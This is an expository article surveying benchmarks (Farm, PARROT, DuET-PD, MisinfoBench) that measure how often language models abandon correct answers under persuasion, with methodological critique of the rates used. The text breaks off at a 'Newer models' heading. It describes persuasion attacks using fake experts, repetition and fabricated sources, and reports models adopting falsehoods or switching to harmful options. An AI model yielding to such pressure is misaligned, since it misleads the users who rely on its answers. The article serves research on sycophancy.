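# Which false claims language models are most easily persuaded to accept

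## What counts as persuading a model of a false claim, and how it is measured

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, then trained further to answer questions. Its prior knowledge is whatever it can state without help from the conversation, such as the author of a novel or the boiling point of water. Users can often get a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one by arguing, insisting or claiming to be an expert. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy.

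Susceptibility is how often a model gives up a correct answer, or accepts a false claim, when someone argues for the falsehood. It differs a great deal between models, and it also differs between claims put to the same model. Differences between claims are harder to measure than they look because the measured rate also depends on the wrong answer the experimenters chose, the format of the question and the denominator they used to calculate the rate.

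In this line of research, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives when asked, with no implication of inner conviction. Persuasion in a conversation does not change the model itself, so a false argument affects its answers only while the argument remains in the conversation. A new conversation starts from the model's prior knowledge.

### The standard experiment

The usual form of the experiment comes from Xu, Lin and colleagues' *The Earth is Flat because…* (2023). Others have since rebuilt the procedure, including Huang, Kwak and An in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026).

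The experimenters first ask the model a question and continue only if it answers correctly, since the test measures whether the model can be persuaded to give up a correct answer. They then send a message that states a false claim, followed by up to three more that argue for it. After each message they ask the question again, leaving this exchange out of the conversation history so that it doesn't affect the model's later replies. They stop when the model no longer answers correctly or after the fourth message. They then ask the question a final time to record whether the model has accepted a wrong answer, kept the correct one or chosen "don't know", which is always an option.

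Xu and colleagues named their collection of questions and arguments Farm, short for "Fact to Misinform". It takes 500 questions from each of three older datasets: BoolQ (yes/no questions), Natural Questions (short factual questions answered with a name or a date), and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). GPT-4, then the strongest model available, answered all 1,500 correctly.

Each question also needs a false claim to argue for. For a yes/no question, this is the opposite of the correct answer. For Natural Questions, Xu and colleagues tried two methods on the same questions. In the denial version, the user says only that the correct answer is wrong, for example that the whale did not swallow Jonah. In the named version, the user argues for a specific wrong answer, in this case Noah, which GPT-4 had picked as an easy mistake to make. TruthfulQA already lists false answers for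 each question, and GPT-4 picked one from each list.

The arguments either simply repeat the claim or use one of the three classical rhetorical appeals: to logic and invented evidence, to the speaker's credentials, or to emotion. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote three passages per appeal, each a little over 200 words long. The logical appeal was the most effective in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the appeal to credentials in the other five.

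### The misinformed rate, and what Farm found

The main measure is the misinformed rate, the share of initially correct answers that have turned wrong after a given number of turns:

$$\text{misinformed rate after } n \text{ turns} = \frac{\text{questions right at first and wrong after turn } n}{\text{questions right at first}}$$

The misinformed rate should be read alongside baseline accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly before anyone tries to persuade it. For each model and question set, the table gives baseline accuracy and then the misinformed rate after four turns, both in per cent. The misinformed rates are averages over the four types of argument.

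| Model | BoolQ (yes/no) | Natural Questions, denial | Natural Questions, named | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 / 16.8 | 91.1 / 34.3 | 91.1 / 10.8 | 96.8 / 20.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 79.5 / 46.1 | 71.8 / 63.3 | 72.6 / 47.8 | 65.3 / 43.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 66.9 / 62.8 | 47.4 / 59.2 | 47.3 / 36.6 | 68.6 / 33.1 |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.6 / 75.4 | 49.0 / 67.8 | 49.1 / 56.7 | 43.0 / 54.7 |
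| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 / 83.0 | 61.5 / 83.4 | 61.7 / 84.1 | 48.0 / 62.4 |

Averaged over the four columns, GPT-4 ended up wrong on 20.7% of the questions it had first answered correctly, ChatGPT on 50.1% and Llama 2 on 78.2%. Xu and colleagues ran the tests in September and October 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. In *PARROT*, a later benchmark by Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni (2025), GPT-5 adopted the user's wrong answer on 4% of questions and GPT-4 on 80%. The differences between columns may have held up better than the rates themselves, though they were not very consistent across models even in 2023. TruthfulQA has the lowest misinformed rate for four of the five models but the second highest for GPT-4. Both Vicuna models were misled most often on the yes/no questions, which were among GPT-4's stronger areas.

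The two middle columns cover the same questions and models and differ only in the wrong answer. GPT-4 gave in about three times as often when the user merely denied the truth as when the user proposed a particular replacement. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4's results on yes/no trivia and on popular misconceptions. Because the choice of wrong answer can affect results this much, a difference between two subjects means little unless we know how the experimenters picked the wrong answers in each.

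Xu and colleagues sorted their questions by topic with a clustering program and reported that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were misled more often on questions about companies and on comparisons of similar things. They concluded that the models were not exceptionally hard to mislead on any topic. This breakdown deserves little weight because its text ranks the named version of Natural Questions as more vulnerable than the denial version, the reverse of the study's own figures.

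### Why raw rates mislead

Suppose someone tests a model on 100 questions from each of two domains. In domain A, the model gets 90 right at first, and persuasion makes it abandon 27 of those correct answers. In domain B, it gets 40 right and abandons 24. In which domain is the model more susceptible?

As a share of all the questions asked, the model is persuaded slightly more often in domain A (27%) than in domain B (24%). As a share of the questions it first answered correctly, it is persuaded far more often in B (60%) than in A (30%). The second measure is better because the model starts with only 40 correct answers in B, so it can be persuaded to abandon at most 40, and its low rate on the first measure mostly reflects ignorance. Papers differ in which total they divide by. Farm's formula divides by the number of questions initially answered correctly, while the formula that Huang and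 colleagues print under the same name divides by the number of all questions.

A second common measure behaves differently again. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the specific wrong answer that the user asserted:

$$\text{follow rate} = \frac{\text{questions on which the model gives the user's wrong answer}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The follow rate includes questions that the model got wrong from the start, including those where it chose the user's wrong answer before the user suggested it. In domain B, the model starts with 60 errors. If each question has three wrong options and the errors are spread evenly across them, about 20 of the 60 already match the user's answer. Adding the 24 flips gives a follow rate of 44%, assuming no other answers change. The same calculation gives about 30% in domain A.

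| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, of 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Flipped to the user's wrong answer | 27 | 24 |
| Flipped, as a share of all questions | 27% | 24% |
| Misinformed rate | 30% | 60% |
| Follow rate (errors spread evenly) | about 30% | about 44% |

The distortion appears in the results of Celebi and colleagues. GPT-4.1 has a follow rate of 10.2% (133 of 1,302 questions), but on 83 of those 133 the model had picked the same wrong option before the user asserted anything.

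So the misinformed rate is the fairest of these for comparing kinds of claim, but lucky guesses can distort it. With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right. Suppose the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Then a score of 40 out of 100 in domain B would come from 20 questions it knows and 20 lucky guesses among the other 80. If every lucky guess flipped, only 4 of the 20 known answers would have flipped, or 20%. The same reasoning for domain A leaves about 87 known answers and 24 flips among them, or 27%, which makes A look worse again. These assumptions are crude, but they show that a high misinformed rate in a domain with low baseline accuracy can come from correct guesses rather than knowledge the model gave up. A "don't know" option helps somewhat. Asking each question several times beforehand, and keeping only the ones the model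 answers correctly every time, would help more.

If a model's first answer was wrong, a challenge may lead it to correct itself. A single flip rate counts these corrections together with cases where the model gives up a correct answer under pressure. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) instead uses four flip rates, which separate right-to-wrong from wrong-to-right changes and distinguish whether the user's opinion was correct.

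### Other hazards of comparing kinds of claim

Answer format often varies with subject matter, which can make their effects hard to separate. A model that wavers has one wrong answer to switch to on a yes/no question, three on a four-option question, and any number on an open question. It may also be able to abstain. ChatGPT retreated to "don't know" at some point in 44% of Farm's yes/no conversations but in only 17% of those on the named version of Natural Questions. The misinformed rate does not count these retreats, although the model has given up a correct answer each time, so it would leave out far more of them in the yes/no set. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which formatting changes that preserved meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and other work in which results changed with the order of the options or with whether the user's input was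 framed as a question or an assertion.

Researchers also choose the wrong answer in different ways. PARROT picks one of the incorrect options at random, whereas Farm used GPT-4 to pick tempting mistakes. Random picking will produce some absurd falsehoods and some very plausible ones, in proportions that depend on the subject. The wrong options in a law exam are mostly things a student might believe, while those in an arithmetic problem may be far from the right answer.

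The persuasive text can also distort comparisons between subjects. If a supposed physician vouches for the medical falsehoods and a supposed attorney for the legal ones, as in PARROT's thirteen domain-specific templates, a difference between medicine and law may come from the speaker rather than the subject. Using the same text for every domain avoids this but creates a smaller problem, because a credential relevant to one subject is irrelevant to another. The cleanest design would pair every speaker with every subject. The type of pressure matters even without credentials. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of eleven frontier models, found almost no relation between how the models rank when given an opposing opinion and how they rank when simply challenged. Which false claims models accept most easily could well depend on the type of pressure too.

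A model's reply to a false argument does not reliably predict its next answer. Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT classify its own earlier replies. In 26% to 46% of conversations, depending on the question set, ChatGPT agreed with the false argument at some point but still answered correctly when asked the question again separately. This was most common for the misconceptions in TruthfulQA and least common for the named version of Natural Questions. Counting persuasion from the replies alone would therefore have overstated it, and more so for misconceptions than for trivia. Huang and colleagues likewise ignore the reply and judge the model by a fresh yes/no question after every turn.

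Farm's procedure stops at the first wrong answer, so the misinformed rate can rise from turn to turn but never fall. Some of the rise would occur without persuasion, because Xu and colleagues sampled the models' answers with a little randomness (a temperature of 0.2), and a model that is unsure will sooner or later answer wrongly by chance. These chance errors should be most frequent on the subjects the model knows least. A control conversation of the same length with no persuasive content would measure them, and *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* includes matched controls of this kind among its requirements for any reported flip rate.

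Finally, the way questions are selected can hide differences in how easily models are persuaded of different claims. Farm holds only questions that GPT-4 could answer, and Huang and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. This makes sense if the aim is to show that models abandon answers they can clearly get right. But both collections probably include few subjects on which even a strong model has low confidence, where one might expect persuasion to be easiest.

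### A simple odds model

Why expect that? A small piece of probability theory makes the reasoning explicit. It is an illustration only and does not describe how language models compute. Treat the model's confidence as a probability, and treat an argument as evidence of a certain strength K, which multiplies the odds in favour of the falsehood:

$$\text{odds of the falsehood after} = K \times \text{odds of the falsehood before}$$

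If K is 20, the argument multiplies the odds of the falsehood by 20. A model that is 99% sure of the truth starts with odds of 1 to 99 for the falsehood and ends with odds of 20 to 99, which is a belief of 20/119, or about 17%. It should still give the right answer. A model that is only 70% sure starts at 30 to 70 and ends at 600 to 70, a belief in the falsehood of about 90%. An argument of this strength should change the model's answer if its initial confidence in the truth is below about 95%.

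Some evidence suggests that models are harder to persuade when they start out more confident. Xu and colleagues estimated the initial confidence of Llama 2 and the smaller Vicuna from the probability each assigned to the word "yes" or "no". The answers the models kept under persuasion had started with higher confidence than those they abandoned. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) also reports that a strong prior gives relative protection against contrary advice. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* finds that pressure has several times more effect on questions where a model is already close to switching its answer.

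This picture also accounts for the gap between the two versions of Natural Questions. "It was not Jonah" is a weaker claim than "it was Noah", so it must start out at least as probable. If a model is 99% sure of Jonah and divides the last 1% evenly over three alternatives, an argument that favors the alternatives together by 20 to 1 raises their combined probability to 17%, while an equally strong argument for Noah alone raises Noah to about 6%. As this predicts, four of Farm's five models accepted the denial more often. Llama 2, which accepted nearly everything, showed no real difference. Xu and colleagues offer another explanation, that a model can reject a specific false assertion more easily than a bare denial. Their data do not distinguish between the two explanations.

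Other evidence fits the odds model badly. An ideal reasoner would learn nothing from hearing the same sentence four times, yet plain repetition raised ChatGPT's misinformed rate by a factor of between 1.4 and 1.7 from the first turn to the fourth, and random slips probably don't account for all of that increase. A bare "are you sure?" contains no evidence about the subject, but in an experiment by Laban and colleagues, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, it flipped 46% of answers on average over ten models and seven tasks. The study of overconfidence just mentioned found that opposing advice moved confidence further than it would move an ideal observer's. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found instead that every model tested updated less than Bayes' theorem requires, though larger models followed it more closely. That study worked with pretrained models weighing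 evidence, while the overconfidence study dealt with advice that contradicted a choice the model had already made, so the extra movement may come from deference to whoever is objecting. The odds model can include deference by making K larger, but K then no longer measures the quality of the argument.

Deference of that kind would also weaken answers the model is sure of. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* found that, for the models most affected by pressure, about half of the total effect came from questions they answered with certainty. Each of these answers is less likely to flip, but there are many of them.

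With those reservations, the odds model predicts that a language model should be easier to persuade of false claims about obscure subjects, because people have written little about them and training will have left the model with only a weak preference for the truth. It also predicts that plausible false claims, meaning those that fit what is generally known, should be easier to get accepted than absurd ones, because they start with better odds and so need a weaker argument. Both predictions assume that K is the same for every claim, which may well be wrong. A model can redo a sum when someone disputes it, which should weaken an argument for a wrong total, but it has no comparable way to check a disputed date.

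## Differences between academic and factual subjects

Subject is the easiest property of a claim to compare, because exam collections already sort their questions into law, physics, history and so on, but differences between subjects are among the hardest to interpret. Law differs from arithmetic in how much text a model has read about it, how believable its wrong answers are, whether a model can work out an answer again when someone disputes it, and perhaps how much people defer to its experts. Any of these could make a model easier to persuade, so if models gave in more often on law than on physics, the comparison alone would not show why.

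Two benchmarks from 2025 report persuasion results by subject. They use very different kinds of pressure, and their results agree only partly.

### One sentence from an expert

Celebi and colleagues asked 22 models each of 1,302 questions twice. The questions covered 13 subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The first prompt contained only the question and its four options. The second added a sentence at the end in which a supposed expert endorsed one of the three wrong options. The expert gave no argument and didn't try again, so PARROT measures deference to a single confident sentence. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the random variation between the two answers.

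The paper gives follow rates by subject for five of the 22 models. The table shows two of them, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). GPT-5 had the lowest follow rate of all 22.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4 follow rate | GPT-5 follow rate | GPT-5, number followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 100 | 98.0% | 9.0% | 9 |
| International law | 120 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 6 |
| Professional law | 100 | 93.0% | 8.0% | 8 |
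| College mathematics | 99 | 88.9% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Philosophy | 100 | 87.0% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Professional psychology | 100 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 3 |
| Abstract algebra | 99 | 85.9% | 2.0% | 2 |
| High school mathematics | 100 | 79.0% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Jurisprudence | 50 | 78.0% | 8.0% | 4 |
| Professional medicine | 100 | 76.0% | 4.0% | 4 |
| College medicine | 100 | 68.0% | 2.0% | 2 |
| Anatomy | 134 | 66.4% | 3.0% | 4 |
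| Elementary mathematics | 100 | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0 |
| All | 1,302 | 80.3% | 3.6% | 47 |

Global facts has the highest follow rate for all five models, from 9% for GPT-5 to 100% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small open model. MMLU's global facts questions mostly concern world statistics such as literacy rates and life expectancy, where a model either remembers roughly the right number or doesn't. Celebi and colleagues attribute the result to weak grounding in obscure facts, which the odds model would also predict. Elementary mathematics has the lowest follow rate for four of the five models. The exception is Qwen, which followed the false claim on 97% of elementary mathematics questions but only 84% of professional medicine questions. Elementary mathematics answers can be checked by calculation, but this doesn't help a model that can't do the calculation.

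### A pooled account that fits one model

The paper's main text gives a more dramatic picture. It sorts subjects into three groups by follow rate, "averaging across all models". The high-risk group, with rates above 85%, includes international law, global facts, philosophy, abstract algebra and college mathematics.

Those figures cannot be averages over 22 models. The mean of the 22 overall follow rates is about 38%, or roughly 490 of the 1,302 questions per model. The five high-risk subjects contain 518 questions, so rates above 85% on all five would account for at least 440 of the 490. That would leave about 50 followed answers across the remaining 784 questions, a follow rate of around 6%, but the same passage gives rates of 60% to 80% for medicine and law.

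The high-risk figures match GPT-4's column. For instance, the text reports that false claims about global facts succeed 98% of the time, which is GPT-4's rate. But the grouping doesn't consistently follow that column either. Professional law (93%) and professional psychology (87%) meet the high-risk threshold but are left out of that group, while anatomy (66%) is in the group described as staying below 60%.

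Abstract algebra shows how much this matters. The main text lists it among the most fragile subjects and claims that newer models remain weak in advanced mathematics. For GPT-4 it ranks seventh of 13. For GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, the three more resistant models in the table, both abstract algebra and college mathematics come in below the model's overall follow rate. The paper's own appendix reads the numbers this way and describes mathematics as slightly less vulnerable in robust models, which contradicts the discussion section. The appendix is right. (The columns for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have a smaller problem, in that their subject counts add up to fewer follows than the totals printed beneath them. Those for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen add up correctly.)

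### Do GPT-5's subjects really differ?

GPT-5 followed the user on 9 of 100 global facts questions and 2 of 99 abstract algebra questions. These samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 5% to 16% for global facts and from under 1% to about 7% for abstract algebra. If each of the 11 cases had been equally likely to fall in either subject, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 6% of the time. This pair is also one of the most lopsided of the 78 possible pairs among 13 subjects, and a few of 78 pairs will look far apart by chance.

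Pooling related subjects gives a more reliable comparison. GPT-5 followed the user on 27 of 370 questions (7.3%) in global facts and the three law subjects, and on 5 of 398 (1.3%) in the four mathematics subjects. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even though the subjects were grouped after the results were known.

Persuasion is also a poor explanation, because the follow rate includes questions on which the model had already chosen the user's wrong option before the user said anything. These made up 35 of GPT-5's 47 follows, which is about the number expected by chance. GPT-5 got 101 questions wrong on the first pass, and the user in PARROT asserts a wrong option picked at random, so the user should name GPT-5's own mistake on about a third of them, or 34.

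In the remaining 12 follows, GPT-5 changed its answer, seven times from a correct one. Even if all 12 were in law and global facts, at least 15 of the 27 follows there would be mistakes GPT-5 made on its own. So the column mostly shows where GPT-5 doesn't know the answer.

GPT-5's misinformed rate is 10 of 1,201, or 0.8%, counting every correct answer that turned wrong, including three that moved to an option the user hadn't proposed. Another 14 answers went from wrong to right, so its accuracy rose slightly under pressure. With a misinformed rate of 0.8%, only about one correct answer would turn wrong in a subject with 100 questions. An experimenter would need about 1,500 questions per subject to tell a rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. PARROT therefore can't rank subjects for models as resistant as GPT-5, at least not with a single sentence of pressure.

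### What holds up for GPT-4

GPT-4 gave up far more answers, so its differences between subjects are easier to trust. The paper reports that its accuracy on global facts fell from about 57% to 2%, so it lost at least 55 of every 57 correct answers. In international law it started at 85%, or about 102 of 120 questions. It then gave the user's option on all but seven questions, so it abandoned at least 95 of those 102 correct answers, or 93%.

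The paper gives no baseline for elementary mathematics, but GPT-4 followed the user on only 43 of the 100 questions. If its baseline there was near its overall 72%, at most about 60% of its correct answers can have changed to the user's option. That is still a large share, but it is clearly smaller than in law or global facts, and this difference remains after the correction that eliminates GPT-5's.

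Celebi and colleagues explain the pattern with the uncertainty-conformity hypothesis, that models defer more where they are less sure. The results for global facts fit this well, but those for international law don't, since GPT-4 answered 85% of the law questions correctly and then gave up nearly all of its correct answers. The hypothesis could still hold if GPT-4 had little confidence in those answers, because a model can be right on most questions without being confident on any of them. A breakdown of confidence by subject would test this. The study recorded the model's confidence on each question, but its tables give confidence only by model and by type of outcome.

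The subject table also omits models with intermediate follow rates. Its five models have overall rates of 3.6%, 10.2%, 16.1%, 80.3% and 94.0%, but 14 of the 22 models fall between 16.1% and 80.3%. Subject differences should be widest in that middle range, because they have little room to show when a model almost never or almost always gives in.

### The expert changes with the subject

In PARROT, the speaker's job title and credentials both change with the subject. The speaker on abstract algebra is a mathematics professor who specializes in the field and has 15 years of research experience. The speaker on anatomy is a board-certified anatomist who has taught medical students for over a decade. The speaker on global facts claims only to have researched the topic extensively.

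How much the differences in wording matter depends on which earlier finding is right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* cites Anagnostidis and Bulian, who found that a source's authority, its stated confidence and the presence of an explanation all affect how easily a model gives in. It also cites Wang and colleagues, who found that user opinions override a model's knowledge whatever expertise the user claims, and that first-person statements sway models more than third-person ones. All the PARROT wordings that the paper prints are in the first person and sound confident, so the differences between them are minor if Wang and colleagues are right.

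Differences in speakers' credentials probably lower the follow rate for global facts. The global facts speaker has the weakest credentials of any in the published examples, yet every model follows that speaker most often. If credentials help at all, a qualified demographer would have been followed at least as often.

The results for law are harder to explain. GPT-4 followed the attorney on 93% of professional law questions and the physician on 76% of professional medicine questions. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models defer in both subjects because people are used to deferring to attorneys and physicians, but since both professions carry that kind of authority, this can't explain the gap. The believable wrong options in law exams might explain it, though PARROT has no measure of plausibility to test this.

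One of the paper's examples shows that subject labels can also hide disagreement about the answer. GPT-4 first answered, correctly according to the key, that a ring (an algebraic structure with addition and multiplication) need not contain a multiplicative identity. When the professor said otherwise, it switched its answer and cited standard definitions in advanced texts. Celebi and colleagues treat this as an invented justification, but many algebra textbooks do require a ring to have an identity, while others don't. GPT-4 still gave in to persuasion, because the professor's sentence didn't mention definitions. But a question whose answer depends on the textbook is an odd test of whether models resist persuasion in mathematics.

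### Three turns of argument

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) applied much heavier pressure in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. Their benchmark, DuET-PD, draws on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, and on SALAD-Bench, a set of questions about safe and harmful behaviour. They used GPT-4o-mini to pick the most plausible wrong option for each question, whereas PARROT picked one at random.

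If a model answered correctly, it received three messages in a row, each of which began by asserting that the wrong option was correct. In six of the seven versions, the message then supported this claim with evidence, logic, an expert, an institution, or an appeal to positive or negative emotions. The seventh only made the assertion. If a model answered wrongly, it received the same kinds of messages in favour of the correct answer. As in Farm, the experimenters repeated the question after every message.

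The table shows four of the nine models tested, and the mean. All figures are percentages averaged over the seven versions. "Corrections accepted" is the share of initially wrong answers that became right after three messages arguing for the truth.

| Model | Knowledge: baseline accuracy | Knowledge: misinformed rate | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Safety: baseline accuracy | Safety: misinformed rate | Safety: corrections accepted |
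|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 51.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1 | 71.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 74.6 | 26.6 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Mean of nine | 38.9 | 79.3 | 93.2 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 54.2 |

Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o keeps its correct stance on MMLU-Pro in only 27.32% of cases. That figure is a share of all the questions, including the 44% that GPT-4o got wrong before anyone argued with it. Of the answers it had right, it kept just under half. That is still poor, and far worse than its result in PARROT, where it gave up only about 8% of its correct answers. Tan and colleagues used harder questions, more tempting wrong answers and pressure that lasted three times as long. Such differences in method change how often a single model gives up correct answers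 by more than most differences between subjects do.

### Knowledge against safety

All nine models gave up correct answers more often on knowledge questions than on safety questions. The gap was trivial for Llama 3.1 and nearly 60 points for Gemma 2.

Models in a sense hold their views on safety more firmly than their views on physics, but they resist valid corrections as well as false claims. They accepted 93% of valid corrections on knowledge questions and 54% on safety questions. GPT-4o rejected almost three-quarters of safety corrections, even though each one argued for the option that the answer key calls safe. Five of the seven open models were more willing to switch from a safe answer to a harmful one than from a harmful answer to a safe one. Safety training therefore seems to make a model harder to persuade without making it much better at telling when it should change its answer.

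Treating this as a comparison of two kinds of false claim has a more basic problem. A typical SALAD-Bench question asks how to set up a fake identity to open a bank account. Two of the options describe ways to do it, and the "correct" answer suggests talking to a financial advisor. That answer is correct as conduct, not as fact. A model can spot it by its tone, and a model that abandons it has agreed to help with a crime rather than believed something false. Models also have an advantage on safety questions because developers train them directly to refuse such requests, but don't train them specifically to defend correct answers about organic chemistry.

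The arguments may also have been weaker on the safety questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote them, and when the experimenters checked whether each misleading argument supported its target, between 4% and 12% failed on the safety questions, depending on the technique, compared with well under 1% on the knowledge questions. Six other models tried to rewrite the failures, and the researchers edited the fewer than 100 that still failed by hand. When GPT-4o-mini refused to pick a tempting wrong option, the experimenters used the first one on the list. Weaker arguments and targets chosen this way would tend to lower the misinformed rate on safety questions for reasons unrelated to how firmly models hold their answers.

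The SALAD-Bench category closest to false claims is misinformation harms, with 50 test questions. Its misinformed rate was 29%, in the middle of the six safety categories, whose rates ranged from 25% to 36%.

### Thirteen subjects from MMLU-Pro

An appendix to the same paper breaks the knowledge results down by subject. The last column of the table below is not in the paper. It is a rough estimate of the misinformed rate among answers the models really knew, using the previous section's correction for lucky guesses and assuming ten options and that every lucky guess flips. It helps to show how much of the ranking comes from guessing. All figures are in per cent.

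| Subject | Baseline accuracy | Misinformed rate | Corrections accepted | Misinformed rate without lucky guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 35.3 | 83.8 | 86.7 | about 80 |
| Chemistry | 25.5 | 75.2 | 87.0 | about 63 |
| Physics | 22.7 | 75.2 | 88.1 | about 60 |
| Business | 27.1 | 74.7 | 88.4 | about 64 |
| Philosophy | 40.4 | 72.0 | 76.3 | about 67 |
| Law | 23.1 | 72.0 | 72.9 | about 56 |
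| Mathematics | 23.0 | 69.0 | 88.0 | about 51 |
| Computer science | 43.2 | 65.5 | 82.1 | about 60 |
| Health | 48.5 | 62.8 | 73.9 | about 58 |
| History | 39.2 | 57.5 | 66.2 | about 49 |
| Economics | 49.0 | 56.4 | 77.6 | about 51 |
| Biology | 61.5 | 55.3 | 78.9 | about 52 |
| Psychology | 54.3 | 54.5 | 74.6 | about 50 |

Tan and colleagues interpret this as a contrast between recall-heavy subjects such as biology and psychology, where models start out accurate and stay firmer, and more interpretive ones such as business and physics, where they accept corrections more readily. Physics is an odd example of an interpretive subject, and baseline accuracy explains the differences between subjects better. Across the 13 subjects, it correlates at about −0.76 with the misinformed rate, so models tend to give up correct answers less often in subjects they know better.

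Part of that correlation comes from guessing. In mathematics the models started at 23% accuracy, little more than twice the 10% expected from blind guessing among ten options, so a large share of their correct answers were probably luck. Excluding those lucky answers eliminates the 14-point gap between mathematics and biology. Engineering still ranks highest after this correction, and history drops to the bottom.

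In mathematics, the models accepted 88% of corrections and 69% of falsehoods, so the truth of the claim made some difference. In law, they accepted 73% of corrections and 72% of falsehoods, so it didn't seem to matter whether the person arguing was right. The gaps in engineering and philosophy were nearly as small, at three and four points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the models were given corrections on questions they got wrong and falsehoods on questions they got right. But a model that accepts both equally often is responding almost entirely to the pressure.

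The subject table gives an overall misinformed rate of 65%, but the mean for the nine tested models is 79%. The numbers fit only if the table also includes the ten versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Tan and colleagues trained during the study on examples of persuasive dialogue. Adding those gives an average baseline accuracy of 37.8% and an average final accuracy of 13.5%, close to the table's 37.9% and 13.3%. If the table does include them, 11 of the 19 models behind each subject's figure are versions of the same small model, and five of those 11 had training that rewarded only resistance.

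Each subject also has only about 50 test questions. In mathematics, an average model gets 11 or 12 of them right, so those are the only correct answers it can be persuaded to abandon, and the 11 Llama variants will largely have gotten the same ones right. Gaps of 10 or even 20 points between subjects could easily come from which questions ended up in the test half.

The two benchmarks' results don't match much either. Psychology has the lowest misinformed rate of the 13 subjects in DuET-PD, but in PARROT, GPT-4's follow rate was higher in professional psychology than overall. In both benchmarks, models are easier to mislead on law than on mathematics, but the gap in DuET-PD is three points before the guessing correction and about five after it.

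Differences in argument quality probably don't drive the ranking of subjects, although GPT-4o-mini wrote a separate argument for every question and may write better arguments about economics than about engineering. Most of the effect comes from the assertion itself. For the seven open models, the bare assertion worked as well as any argument, flipping 76% of correct answers across knowledge and safety together, while emotional appeals flipped 66%. The two OpenAI models responded somewhat more to evidence (41%) than to bare repetition (32%).

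### MisinfoBench and the missing breakdown

*MisinfoBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 2,000 hand-written falsehoods, many about nature, economics or everyday science. Some questions assume that penguins fly or that giraffes hunt monkeys, and some planted answers claim that inflation lowers prices. The paper gives results by task, language and length of conversation but not by subject, although a breakdown by subject should be possible because each item has a keyword such as "Earth's Rotation" or "Historical Events".

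Its results by task are still relevant because they show how much resistance can vary with the same pool of falsehoods. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-4o, acting as judge, found that the model rejected the falsehood or stuck to the truth.

| How the falsehood reached the model | Mean of 16 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question with a false premise, asked directly | 77 | 100 | 95 |
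| The same kind of question, after a false passage earlier in a long conversation | 40 | 95 | 85 |
| A false premise, with fabricated material and an instruction to answer from it | 19 | 24 | 60 |
| An ordinary question, with fabricated material and an instruction to answer from it | 9 | 10 | 32 |

GPT-4o caught every false premise when the user just asked a question, but only about a quarter when the user supplied a fake source and told it to rely on that source. These are not misinformed rates, because a model that answers from the supplied material may be following instructions without accepting the claim. Still, changing how the falsehood was presented lowered the detection rate by 76 points, more than any subject difference in this section that remains after correction.

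Yang and colleagues found smaller effects of language and length. Models generally recognized misleading questions best in English, and mixing English with Chinese made them worse at it. In the two models they tested with conversations of different lengths, resistance was weakest at 10 or 11 rounds and recovered after about 23, perhaps because the false passage had less influence in a longer context.

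### History, geography and science

The only evidence on history in these benchmarks is the 50 test questions in DuET-PD. They suggest that models hold their historical answers comparatively firmly. The misinformed rate of 57% is among the four lowest, and after the guessing correction it is the lowest. History also has the lowest rate of accepted corrections, 66%, so the firmness applies to wrong answers as well as right ones. If models simply knew little history and deferred to anyone who sounded sure, one would expect both rates to be high. But the evidence is weak, because there are only 50 questions, the results are pooled over a mix of models in which Llama 3.1 8B has a majority, and the appendix doesn't give history results for individual models.

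Neither PARROT nor DuET-PD includes geography as a subject. The closest is PARROT's global facts, which covers countries and populations, and all five models followed the user most on that subject. It would be a mistake to extend that result to geography in general. A literacy rate is a half-remembered number with several believable alternatives close to it, whereas the capital of France is famous. If the odds model is right, a model should give up the literacy rate much more easily than the capital, for reasons unrelated to geography as a subject.

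In the natural sciences, the DuET-PD figures differ in line with baseline accuracy, with biology at 55% and physics and chemistry both at 75%. Correcting for guesses narrows the gap to about ten points. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how several models answer questions of settled science when the user is a sceptic. Presenting the matter as a debate with two reasonable sides was not the main way the models failed, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

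### Newer models

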